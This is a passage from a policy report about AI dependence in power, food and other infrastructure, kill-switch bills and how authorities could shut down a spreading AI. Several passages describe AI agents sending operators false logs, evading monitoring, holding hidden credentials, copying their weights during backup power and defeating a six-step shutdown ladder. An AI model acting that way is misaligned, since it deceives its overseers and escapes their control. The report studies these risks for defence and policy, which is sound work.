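days. Two days' supply of milk runs out in two days if deliveries stop completely. It lasts four days if staff working by hand can deliver half the usual amount, and ten days if they can deliver 80%. Since the company needed about three weeks to restore its main systems, even 80% would not have kept the milk shelf full throughout. Shops with other suppliers could have made up some of the difference.

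Staff can take orders by telephone, print lists of goods and load lorries without the usual software. They have more trouble finding one product among tens of thousands, using the oldest stock first and billing customers correctly. After hackers disrupted the British retailer Marks & Spencer in spring 2025, the company reported that working by hand had increased food waste and delivery costs. Manual work can therefore keep food moving but still be too expensive to continue for long.

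The case is only indirect evidence about removing an AI, because the company did not lose an AI and always intended to restore its systems. But it shows that software can be essential to food supply without having aims or general intelligence. If a general AI took over the same work, losing it suddenly could cause at least as much disruption, though a planned removal would cause less.

### Carnegie's diagnosis

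Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) give the fullest warning about this trend in *Load-Bearing*, a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 3 December 2026. After a year of research, they conclude that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They expect AI to gradually replace workers, which would increase dependence on it and leave people fewer opportunities to intervene or reverse course. They want operators to make AI use more resilient now, before changes become too expensive.

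Pendleton and colleagues compare AI with the internet. Utilities gradually connected their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. That history resembles drift and suggests that utilities may keep a technology that makes them less safe because working without it would cost too much.

Most known uses of AI on power grids do not justify calling it essential. Suppose a company loses its AI forecasts and returns to an older method, which raises the typical error on a 50,000-megawatt grid from 2% to 3%. It now has to keep 1,500 megawatts in reserve instead of 1,000. If each extra megawatt costs $20 an hour, the change costs about $88 million a year. Customers would pay more but would still have electricity. AI would be essential only if the company could not run the older method or buy the extra reserve.

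Pendleton and colleagues also stress that the dependence is mutual, because AI needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications. Americans for Responsible Innovation describe how fragile these supplies can be. Most AI data centres have backup power only for short interruptions, and a large transformer can take months or years to replace. Much of the data centres' traffic also passes through a few exchange points, so one with electricity could still be unable to reach its users.

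A blackout could last longer if the grid and an AI depend on each other. For example, a grid operator might plan its recovery with an AI that runs in a data centre on the same grid, with 24 hours of backup power. If engineers cannot restore the data centre's supply in that time, they lose the AI while they still need it. The operator could guard against this by running the AI in its own control centre, where emergency generators last longer, or by practising recovery without it.

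Data centres also affect the grid by using so much power. In December 2025, PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia, Pennsylvania and several other states, secured about 6,600 megawatts less than it needed for reliable service in 2027 and 2028, according to the American Security Project. Data centres accounted for 97% of the expected growth in demand. This demand gives data centre owners bargaining power over what utilities build, but it does not give an AI control over power stations.

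A large data centre can disturb the grid by disconnecting suddenly. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused data centres to switch to their own backup supplies, which removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid within moments. A sudden drop in demand raises the grid's frequency, so anyone planning to cut power to data centres would need to give grid operators time to reduce supply as well.

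### The outages of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, a technical fault stopped air traffic across the United States. According to Daily Baltic's *Digital dependence can disrupt society without AI or hackers* (2026), which summarises a commentary by Kristjan Port, the fault began with a router that technicians had installed while replacing copper cables with fibre. The router tried to connect too often and disrupted other parts of the network. Staff could no longer be sure that their communications and radar information were reliable, so they grounded aircraft.

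Outages also hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency between 11 and 17 November. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that officials and companies had found no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack. Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its own outage. But AI contributed indirectly to at least one of the others. The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to work on security flaws, which organisations are hurrying to fix because AI is finding so many.

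These events are evidence of fragility, not of AI control. The aviation system's fallback was to stop, which is reasonable because passengers waiting in an airport are safe. A power or water company needs a fallback that maintains some supply, because losing it harms customers.

Port argues that organisations have become less able to keep working when something goes wrong. He points to July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks that had made no mistake themselves. General AI could create a similar shared weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation note that many products run on models from a few companies, and cite a US standards agency's warning about this "algorithmic monoculture".

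Suppose 20 power companies each use an AI that fails on 1% of days. If they use unrelated models, two or more will fail together on fewer than 2% of days, and the companies still working can usually help those that aren't. If they all use the same model and every fault affects all of them, each company's AI still fails on only three or four days a year, but all 20 fail on the same days, so none can rely on a neighbour's spare staff and power.

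An AI could also become unavailable for financial reasons. Lee asks what operators would do if a market crash put their AI supplier out of business overnight, and whether they could still run their equipment manually or with older systems. Such a failure would test how hard the AI is to remove, although nobody would have decided to remove it and operators would not have the months of preparation that the Pentagon had.

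### Should AI itself count as critical infrastructure?

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their loss would debilitate security, the economy, or public health and safety. The government recognises 16 sectors, including energy, water, and food and agriculture. In 2026, two organisations proposed adding AI. The American Security Project wants a sector for large AI data centres. Americans for Responsible Innovation would also include the companies that develop models, the chip supply chain and the services that deliver AI to customers.

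CISA's framework has four tests for designating a new critical infrastructure sector. The sector's assets must serve common functions, disrupting them must cause debilitating harm, existing rules must fail to manage the risks, and the sector must benefit from the coordination that designation brings. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI passes all four, largely because so many other sectors now use it and no agency has authority that matches its risks.

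In 2024, the government declined to add space systems or the bioeconomy (products and industries based on biology) to its list of critical infrastructure sectors. Officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made little sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that AI faces distinctive threats, such as the theft of model weights and the poisoning of training data. This answers the objection about the bioeconomy better than the one about space, because the more widely other sectors use AI, the stronger the case for letting each sector's existing regulator supervise it.

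A paper from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, opposes using critical infrastructure policy to regulate AI because the policy is, in its view, so vague and broad that it could cover nearly anything. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has been shifting its focus from broad sectors to the particular systems whose failure would do most harm, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. By November 2026, CISA had chosen about 100 vital companies for talks about security, according to *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026).

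The US government might protect AI companies without creating a new critical infrastructure sector for them. In CyberScoop's article *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, former homeland security official Matt Hayden said that a programme introduced in July 2026 lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. He expected departments to fight over who would lead a new sector. Bob Kolasky, who co-wrote *Load-Bearing*, told CyberScoop that he expected OpenAI, Anthropic and data-centre operators to receive critical infrastructure status eventually.

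### Would the status make AI harder to remove?

Critical infrastructure status would not by itself forbid anyone to switch off AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes a system of voluntary partnerships between government and companies. Hayden listed benefits such as free security software, help after attacks and information about threats. Power stations belong to a recognised critical infrastructure sector, and their owners regularly close them.

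Other laws can stop an owner from closing something essential. In May 2025, the US Energy Department used emergency powers to order a coal-fired power station in Michigan to stay open, days before its owner planned to shut it, and later renewed the order. Those powers came from an electricity law, not from the sector's critical status. But if officials came to regard an AI service as equally necessary, they might seek similar powers over it. It would then be hard for even the AI's developer to retire it.

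The proposals could also make an AI harder to remove. The American Security Project calls for "continuity of compute", meaning AI data centres that keep running through attacks and accidents. It describes duplicating whole systems and spreading important work across sites hundreds of miles apart. These measures would protect a hospital from losing its AI in a storm, but anyone trying to remove a harmful AI would have to stop it at several sites, each designed to take over if another failed.

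The same status could make removal easier if officials learned from it where AI was running and what depended on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies in the sector to report serious incidents and the government to identify the most important ones. Officials who had that information before an emergency could replace the riskiest systems first.

The effect of the rules would depend largely on what they were meant to keep going. Requiring a hospital to maintain its AI service through any emergency would increase dependence, but if the hospital had to keep treating patients instead, it would have a reason to maintain a fallback. US regulators already require the largest banks to write plans for their own orderly closure, even though these banks are critical to the economy. Regulators could require a similar plan from a large AI supplier, showing how its customers would keep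 working if it stopped operating.

### From dependence to control

An AI that people depend on gains control only if somebody gives it write access to control systems or staff stop checking its advice. Power companies have relied on computer forecasts for years, but they leave second-by-second control to formulas that engineers can inspect. Known uses of AI on the grid still follow that pattern.

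Growing complexity could push operators to hand more decisions to software. Staff can discuss the schedules of 500 power stations, but not those of 5 million home batteries. One person spending a second on each battery would need 58 days without a break. Operators will therefore automate such decisions, but they need not use a general AI. A narrow program is usually cheaper and faster, and engineers can test it more thoroughly.

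A general AI could gain influence over equipment by writing or adjusting the narrow programs that run it. A utility that keeps AI out of its control room could still run its pumps with code an AI wrote. Americans for Responsible Innovation cite a 2025 survey in which 51% of professional developers used AI tools every day. They also describe a July 2025 attack on Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant with about 964,000 installations. An intruder put harmful instructions into the official version, and they failed to run only because they contained an error.

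Regulators have little information to measure any of this. The GAO, the US government's auditor, found gaps in federal assessments of AI risk to critical infrastructure, including in how agencies identified risks and judged their severity. New York has begun to collect better information. On 17 September 2026, its Public Service Commission gave electricity, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations, Utility Dive reports. Utilities will also have to report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

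New York's definition of AI covers software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. A list of AI uses based on this definition could give equal weight to a program that finds overgrown trees and one that controls a battery. To measure how much AI controls, regulators would need to collect several figures for each use.

| Figure to collect | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Megawatts, litres or deliveries that the AI can change without approval | Direct control |
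| Time staff have to object, and the share of planted errors they catch | Whether human approval means anything |
| Date of the last full day without the AI, and how much service continued | Dependence |
| Model and supplier, and how many other operators use them | Risk of many failures at once |
| Who sets the AI's limits, and how often they have changed | Movement towards level 4 |
| Share of control software written by AI that staff can repair without it | Indirect influence |

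The rate at which staff reject an AI's advice is hard to interpret. If they reject one schedule in 10,000, the AI may be excellent or the staff may not be checking its work. Planting errors can help distinguish the two by testing whether staff notice them. Airport security managers add false images of weapons to X-ray scans and record whether screeners spot them. A grid operator could similarly put faulty schedules into a training simulator.

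Suppose a grid supplies 20,000 megawatts. An AI runs 600 megawatts of batteries by itself and writes schedules, which staff approve, for another 12,000 megawatts of power stations. If only the batteries count, the AI controls 3% of the supply. That figure is fair if staff catch 48 of 50 errors planted in the schedules to test them. If they catch only five, their approval adds little, and the AI's share is closer to 63%.

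## Can authorities shut down an AI that has spread?

Neither federal nor state authorities in the US could quickly and legally cut the electricity to an AI that had escaped its operator's control, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab. Regulators could therefore lack a quick, legal way to stop an AI even if they knew exactly how much of a power grid it controlled.

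Cutting the power works best when officials know where an AI is running, but one that has spread may be in dozens of data centres or on machines that nobody has listed.

### From monitoring to cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues describe a ladder of six responses. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most expensive.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
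| 1. Detect the activity | The developer or the company using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect the AI from networks and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the building | The data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
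| 5. Force network companies to cut the building off | Internet carriers, exchanges and data centre landlords | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut the grid connection | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Agents have already caused problems at the first two steps. In tests, some showed signs that they could evade monitoring, and some obtained credentials and accounts their operators did not know about.

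A single cause could defeat several of the five other steps to try first. If each failed one time in ten for unrelated reasons, all five would fail together only once in 100,000 emergencies, but a shared cause would make this more likely. For example, an AI that sent its operator false records could hide its activity, keep its secret accounts and leave people arguing about whether anything was wrong. It might also persuade, deceive or threaten those who could order a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues therefore think a hostile AI would try to make several safeguards fail at once.

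The main example is a moderately dangerous AI. A developer licenses a model to a mid-sized company, which adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented equipment. The licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent. Over several weeks, the agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. The company notices nothing because the agent sends it false logs. Officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation, but they would be less likely to do so in a case like this one.

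### How an order to cut the power could fail

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways such an order could fail, including difficulty finding the AI, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainty.

An AI that has spread is hard to find because many more buildings could run a copy than could have trained the original, and those buildings tend to be smaller and less conspicuous.

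Colgan and colleagues also cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages* describes how a substation fire in Loudoun County, Virginia, left data centres on backup power for several days in summer 2025. Officials who cut off grid power would therefore have to stop the generators too, either by entering the site or by getting the operator to help. But an operator willing to stop the generators could just as easily switch off the computers.

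If officials cut the power to a data center, even a short period on backup power could give an AI there enough time to copy itself elsewhere. If its weights fill one terabyte, it could send them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. Officials would do better to cut the network first, but that may require many private companies to act together.

The law could cause much longer delays. According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), grid rules were not written for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or a computing facility that endangers people thousands of miles away. The emergency powers that kept a Michigan power station open in 2025 exist mainly to maintain supply, so they are poorly suited to cutting it off. If private companies refuse to act, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic option is to go to court,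 and they call grid disconnection a weak backstop at best.

*There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* is more optimistic, arguing that a site using hundreds of megawatts cannot move the way software can because it needs land, cooling, transformers and permits. Cutting off a few such sites could therefore greatly reduce what an AI could do, even if smaller copies survived. That would do little about the agent in the Brown example, which needs only some rented equipment.

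Colgan and colleagues consider only US law and AI systems that could not quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. They accept that cutting the power would probably fail if an agent could move faster than officials could detect it and issue an order. They add that some agents seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device, but the replication tests do not justify so broad a claim, because the machines in those tests had no real defences.

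### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require certain companies to have the technical ability to stop an AI model running, cut off its users and suspend particular accounts. It would apply to companies that operate an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, offer that system to others through an online service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

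The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order the company to use these abilities after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that an incident had occurred. An incident counts if, outside structured testing, an AI system:

- interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
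- hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system; or
- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, warn users where possible and preserve the model's weights. CISA would then verify that it had obeyed. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. It could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

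A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. One that earned $500 million a year from its AI, or about $1.4 million a day, could not keep paying for long. One that earned $30 billion a year, or about $82 million a day, could afford the fine. The government could also sue to make a company comply.

Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out that the bill's exemption for structured testing would seem to exclude an event identical to the attack that prompted it. The agent in the Brown example could also fall outside the bill's requirements, because the mid-sized company would probably earn too little from it to need a switch and the developer's own switch would not reach it. The bill lets CISA widen the definition of the companies and systems covered, but does not let it remove the testing exemption.

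Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how to stop it. This is slightly unfair to the Kill Switch Act, which requires a working switch and inspections. But the switch would mainly help with steps 2 and 3 of their ladder, and only for copies that the company controls.

At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Otherwise, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers and Lieu will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat. However, President Trump said before the election that he would veto Democratic legislation, according to Giella's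 *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026).

A Senate bill from the Republican John Kennedy would also have required AI developers to give people a way to shut their systems down. Another Republican, Rand Paul, blocked it on 16 September, Touchberry reported in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (2026).

### Who would decide, and what would they switch off?

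In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) object to the proposals for kill switches. They argue that it is "dangerously unclear" who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

Some of the concern about who decides on a shutdown is political. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, notes that the Trump administration would decide, and that it had already ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude during a dispute over contract terms. A government that could close any large AI service might use the threat to get its way in unrelated disputes. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring consultation and a report to Congress, and by allowing court review. But the president appoints all the officials involved, and a service could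 be offline for weeks before a court ruled.

The US government can already shut down some AI without a kill switch law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

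Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare that this episode revealed enormous government power with no coherent legal standard for using it. Supporters of the bill cite the same episode in its favour. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says the department had to "awkwardly use an export law". This is a good argument against having no law at all, because without the bill officials would still have powers that Congress wrote for other purposes, but it does not show that the bill's own standard is clear enough.

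Deciding what to shut off is hard because thousands of products may use the same model. Under the bill, CISA is to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down or disabling one capability, and any order must be proportionate. But one ground for action is that an AI pursued an unintended goal, which could describe anything from a minor mistake to a disaster. How far an order could go would depend largely on how officials and courts interpreted "proportionate".

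A commentary in CyberScoop argues that a compulsory kill switch would be a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers could exploit. It compares the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave US authorities a way to read protected messages. The comparison is imperfect because the bill would let officials give orders but leave the switch with the company, which can already turn off its own service. Still, an attacker who took over the switch or forged a convincing order could cut off every hospital that relied on the model.

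Giella reports that Bill Gates doubts the switch is needed yet and prefers mandatory monitoring, because AI systems cannot yet seize computers and make themselves impossible to shut down. Lieu replied to this kind of argument in August by pointing to hacks that AI agents had already carried out (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Gates is right that none of those agents proved impossible to stop. But monitoring is of limited use if nobody can act on what it reveals, and companies can build and test a switch more safely before an emergency than during one.

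Supporters also argue that reliable controls would help companies sell AI. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, said, "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." If he is right, customers would trust AI with more important work because somebody could switch it off. They might then depend on it so heavily that nobody would want to shut it down.

### When essential services depend on the AI

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to fully shut them down, and to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*).

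The Kill Switch Act directs CISA to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. It suggests moving operations that depend on the AI to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version would be quick to restore but might have the same fault.

Both bills rightly make people consider the damage a shutdown could do. But as more hospitals and utilities come to rely on the AI, officials who weigh that damage will need stronger evidence of danger to justify a shutdown. Neither bill would require those hospitals and utilities to keep a fallback, so the people able to shut down the AI would have little control over how much harm a shutdown caused.

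Officials could reduce the disruption by shutting the AI down in stages. They might cut off office workers and casual users immediately and give hospitals three days to switch systems. This would work well if the AI had an ordinary fault, but a hostile AI would still be running where it could do the most harm.

The June suspension is weak evidence about how officials would handle such a choice. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were new, so few organisations had yet built essential services around them, and customers could use other models.

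### Why nobody could prove that every copy was gone

Stopping an AI service is easier than destroying the model behind it. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Peter Barnett (2026) calls verifiable deletion of AI weights an unsolved problem.

Training a model creates many copies of it, because developers spread the weights across many chips and regularly save versions in case something goes wrong. The weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even a tamper-proof record of the training might miss a theft, because an attacker could extract weights by measuring physical signals from the chips. The developer could also keep a secret copy much more easily than an outsider could take one. If inspectors search and find no more copies, that does not prove that none exist.

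This matters less if a country only needs to stop an AI that is doing harm, since a stored copy does nothing until somebody runs it. But if rival countries agree to give up a dangerous model, it matters much more, because each may suspect the other of keeping a copy. The Kill Switch Act does not aim to delete the model. Preserving the weights would help investigators learn what went wrong and let the company restore the service after a mistaken order, but it would also let a harmful model return.

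Barnett assesses 15 developments that could stop governments from restraining AI, and rates five of them as almost impossible to reverse:

- continued progress in algorithms, which reduces the computing power needed to train a capable model;
- new methods of building AI, or models that become more capable when people run them for longer;
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model;
- the release of such a model; and
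- the release of an AI that can operate autonomously.

Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause catastrophic harm directly, contribute substantially to building another model that could, or do either after modification.

Barnett rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, a step below almost impossible. The lower rating is plausible because a country can retrain its workers but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. However, the ratings are his own judgements, and in an emergency, a dependence that takes ten years to reverse might be no easier to undo than the spread of those weights.

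Barnett would rather stop people from training dangerous models than try to control the models afterwards. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while running it may take only a few. His plan would let people keep using existing AI that is not catastrophically dangerous, so they would have to give up less. It would not help much if an AI turned out to be dangerous after people had come to depend on it.

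### One site, many sites and unlisted machines

The prospects for a shutdown differ greatly depending on where the copies are and who controls the machines.

| Where the AI is running | What authorities need | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One known data centre | A cooperative operator or a way to compel one | Acting before the AI moves |
| Many data centres with cooperative owners | A complete list and a coordinated order | Missing a site, or harming people who depend on the AI |
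| Machines that nobody has listed | A way to find and clean each machine | Knowing when the job is finished |

If the AI ran in only one data centre, a cooperative operator could shut down the computers without involving the grid. If the operator refused, officials would face the legal delays that Colgan and colleagues describe. The AI would still have to find somewhere else to run, which may be difficult for a large model.

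An AI that runs in many places has no single plug to pull, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). But the June suspension suggests that this need not matter if one company controls access. Anthropic could withdraw both models from its customers without visiting each data center, and users had no copies of the weights to run themselves.

Coordinating a shutdown is harder when data centres have separate owners. Suppose 50 data centres each have a 98% chance of carrying out an order correctly within an hour. The chance that all of them succeed is about 36%. If officials repeat the order an hour later at the sites that failed, with the same odds, the chance that all 50 have complied rises to about 98%. Repeating the order therefore works well against an AI that stays where it is, but an AI that could use one surviving site to restart itself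 at the others would undo much of the work between attempts.

Copies of an AI on unlisted machines are the hardest to shut down. Police faced a similar problem with Emotet, a criminal network of infected computers. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over its servers and used them to send out an update that removed the program in April. Criminals had revived Emotet by November. Independent copies of an AI might be harder to remove because they would not necessarily take instructions from a central server.

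Colgan and colleagues take their definition of loss of control from a 2025 report on emergency preparedness by the research organisation RAND. It covers situations in which people fail to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results. They distinguish this from human misuse and ordinary system failures, because in those cases the system has an owner whom officials can order to act. If copies of an AI are on unlisted machines, officials may not know whom to order.

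In a separate 2025 RAND paper, Michael Vermeer explored three last resorts against a rogue AI that had spread worldwide. The first is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which could damage electronics over a huge area. The second is shutting down the global internet, and the third is using specialised AI tools against the rogue system.

An electromagnetic pulse would also destroy equipment that hospitals and water companies need, and shielding at some data centres might protect the AI. Shutting down the internet would stop copies from using it to communicate, but they could keep running and reconnect later. Specialised AI tools would probably do the least damage if they worked, but people would have to trust them with access to a vast number of machines.

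Copying an AI widely can increase the harm these options would do, even if nobody uses the AI. A hospital that had never bought AI would suffer if the authorities had to disable its electronics or internet connection to remove someone else's AI. Officials would probably prefer to clean machines gradually and tolerate some surviving copies, as they do with computer viruses, unless those copies could cause a catastrophe.

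### What a shutdown exercise would have to demonstrate

A company could show that its off switch works by turning off a model at a quiet time, but an exercise would have to be much harder to show that authorities could stop an AI in an emergency. Organisers could run a harmless program on an isolated network to imitate an AI agent, giving it its own accounts and the ability to restart itself. Officials would start with an ambiguous warning and would not know where every copy was.

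The organisers would measure how long it took to detect the program, decide what to do and carry out the shutdown. Against an AI that can move, the attempt succeeds only if

t(detect) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(move),

where t(move) is the time the AI needs to establish itself on a machine outside the authorities' reach. Suppose detection takes ten days, the decision takes one day and the switch takes two hours. If the AI needs five days to move, a faster switch would not help. The authorities would have to detect the AI much sooner or make it harder for the AI to move.

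The exercise should include failures and deception. One data centre operator might not answer the telephone, and another might receive false records showing that the program has stopped. Backup generators should start when the grid connection fails. Organisers should also send companies a forged shutdown order to see whether they reject it. Officials should have to communicate without any software that depends on the AI.

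In a shutdown exercise, hospitals, utilities and other users would need to work without the AI for at least a week. Otherwise the exercise would show that authorities could turn the AI off, but not that its users could manage without it.

Hiding copies of an imitation AI would test how well officials can search. If they repeatedly found about 90% of those copies, a search for a real AI that found 180 copies would probably have missed about 20. It could have missed many more if the real AI was better at hiding than the imitation.

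Failing the exercise would be more informative than passing it, because officials who could not remove a harmless program from a few thousand machines would be unlikely to remove a hostile AI from millions.

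## Which access restrictions could slow the path?

Officials cannot count on cutting power to stop an AI that has already spread. Colgan and colleagues call this a weak backstop at best. Restrictions put in place earlier could matter more. Some limit where an AI can run, some ensure that its users can manage without it, and others limit which machines it can control. Nearly all of them have yearly costs, which often fall on people who would benefit little.

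### Restrictions on copying

A developer can retire an AI completely only if nobody else has its weights. The developer can protect the weights by storing them on a few machines, letting only a few employees reach those machines, requiring two people to approve any transfer, and limiting how fast data can leave. The speed limit works best for large models. Copying a 5,000-gigabyte model out of a data centre could take about an hour over a fast connection, but would take 58 days at one megabyte a second, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic introduced such limits in 2025.

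These measures slow down the developer's own researchers. They also weaken as the developer rents space in more data centres, because each one adds people and machines that could leak the weights. Protection gets harder as capable models shrink, too, because smaller models take less time to copy. At one megabyte a second, copying a 100-gigabyte model would take 28 hours. Developers publish little about attempted thefts, so outsiders have hardly any evidence of how well the measures work.

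An AI that got hold of its weights would still need somewhere to run them. Cloud companies could ask customers to prove who they are before renting them AI chips, much as banks do before opening an account. The US Commerce Department proposed a rule like this for foreign customers in January 2024. An AI has no identity documents, so it would have to steal an identity, set up a shell company or find a human accomplice, and each of these leaves investigators something to trace.

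Cloud companies would pay for the identity checks and probably pass the cost on to honest customers. An AI could avoid the checks by renting from a careless reseller or from a company in a country that doesn't require them. Checks that applied only to large orders would miss small models that run on a single chip. Identity checks also wouldn't stop an AI from breaking into other people's machines, which is how the agents in the Palisade tests spread.

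Companies that use agents can give each one a monthly spending limit and a list of approved suppliers, and require an employee's approval before it opens accounts or installs software. A limit of $500 a month would be too low to run even the smaller self-copying Qwen model, whose chip costs at least $730 a month, but two agents could pool their budgets. A supplier list that left out computing companies would block such purchases even if agents pooled their budgets.

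Such limits might have hindered the agents in the 2026 security tests that looked for money or reused other agents' accounts. But an agent with strict limits often has to stop and wait for an employee. Employees may loosen the limits each time this happens, and nobody has much reason to tighten them again. Common standards could make it easier to keep the limits strict. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2026, would have a US standards agency write guidelines for controlling agents (McEachran, 2026, *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*).

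### Keeping a second supplier and an exit plan

The Pentagon could replace Claude because other models were available. Many industrial sites don't have that choice with their automation supplier. The SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training, asked industrial security staff what would happen if their main automation supplier disappeared overnight. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Martin Hinton, 2026) reports that 58% said they would become unable to operate within a year, and only 10% said they could carry on indefinitely. Asked about switching suppliers, 42% said it would take one to three years and 28% said three to five years. Another 6% said they would have to rebuild the facility.

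The question was about automation in general, but suppliers have started to put AI inside industrial equipment. A utility could therefore find its AI as hard to replace as its controllers. The utility could reduce this risk by insisting on a contract that lets it switch off the AI features itself and keep using the rest of the equipment.

An exit plan sets out what would replace an AI, who would do the work, how long it would take and how the organisation would get its data back. EU law already requires banks and other financial firms to have tested exit plans for outside computer services that support their critical functions. Lawmakers could extend this requirement to utilities.

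The organisation pays for the second contract and for testing the plan, and its customers may end up paying through higher prices. The plan goes out of date if staff build tools that work only with the main AI, as happened with Maven. Two suppliers may also sell products that run on the same model. Switching between them would help in a dispute over price, but not if the model had a dangerous fault.

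### Practising without the AI

A drill can reveal whether a fallback works, which many staff at industrial sites do not know. In a SANS survey of 696 staff, only 15% said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, 34% said they were partly capable of this, and 40% did not know (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*).

SANS separately asked senior executives what would happen if attackers took over their company's office network, and all who answered expected production to continue. The results for the two groups are not directly comparable, because SANS asked them different questions and did not say how many executives took part. But they suggest that the people who approve exit plans may be too confident in them.

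Among organisations that test their plans at least once a year and include control systems in their wider recovery plans, 46% thought they could restore their most critical site within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. SecurityWeek reported a similar pattern in the institute's 2024 survey, in which organisations that tested more often were more confident about working by hand.

This is weak evidence that drills work, because well-run organisations may both test more and recover faster. Organisations can also be overconfident about how fast they will recover. Hinton mentions another company's finding that real recoveries take about twice as long as planned. Regulators could get better evidence by randomly choosing which utilities start regular drills first, then comparing how all the utilities cope with real failures.

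Drills require overtime pay and can make service slower or less safe while they last. They are less useful if managers always choose quiet days or leave out the people who would do the work. Executives told SANS that plant managers and frontline operators had to attend only 58% of their exercises. An organisation should not let the AI choose the date, since it could pick the easiest day.

### Keeping skilled people

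Drills help little if nobody remembers how to do the work. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, gives the example of COBOL, an old programming language that many US government systems still use but introductory courses rarely teach. When millions of Americans lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment payments going.

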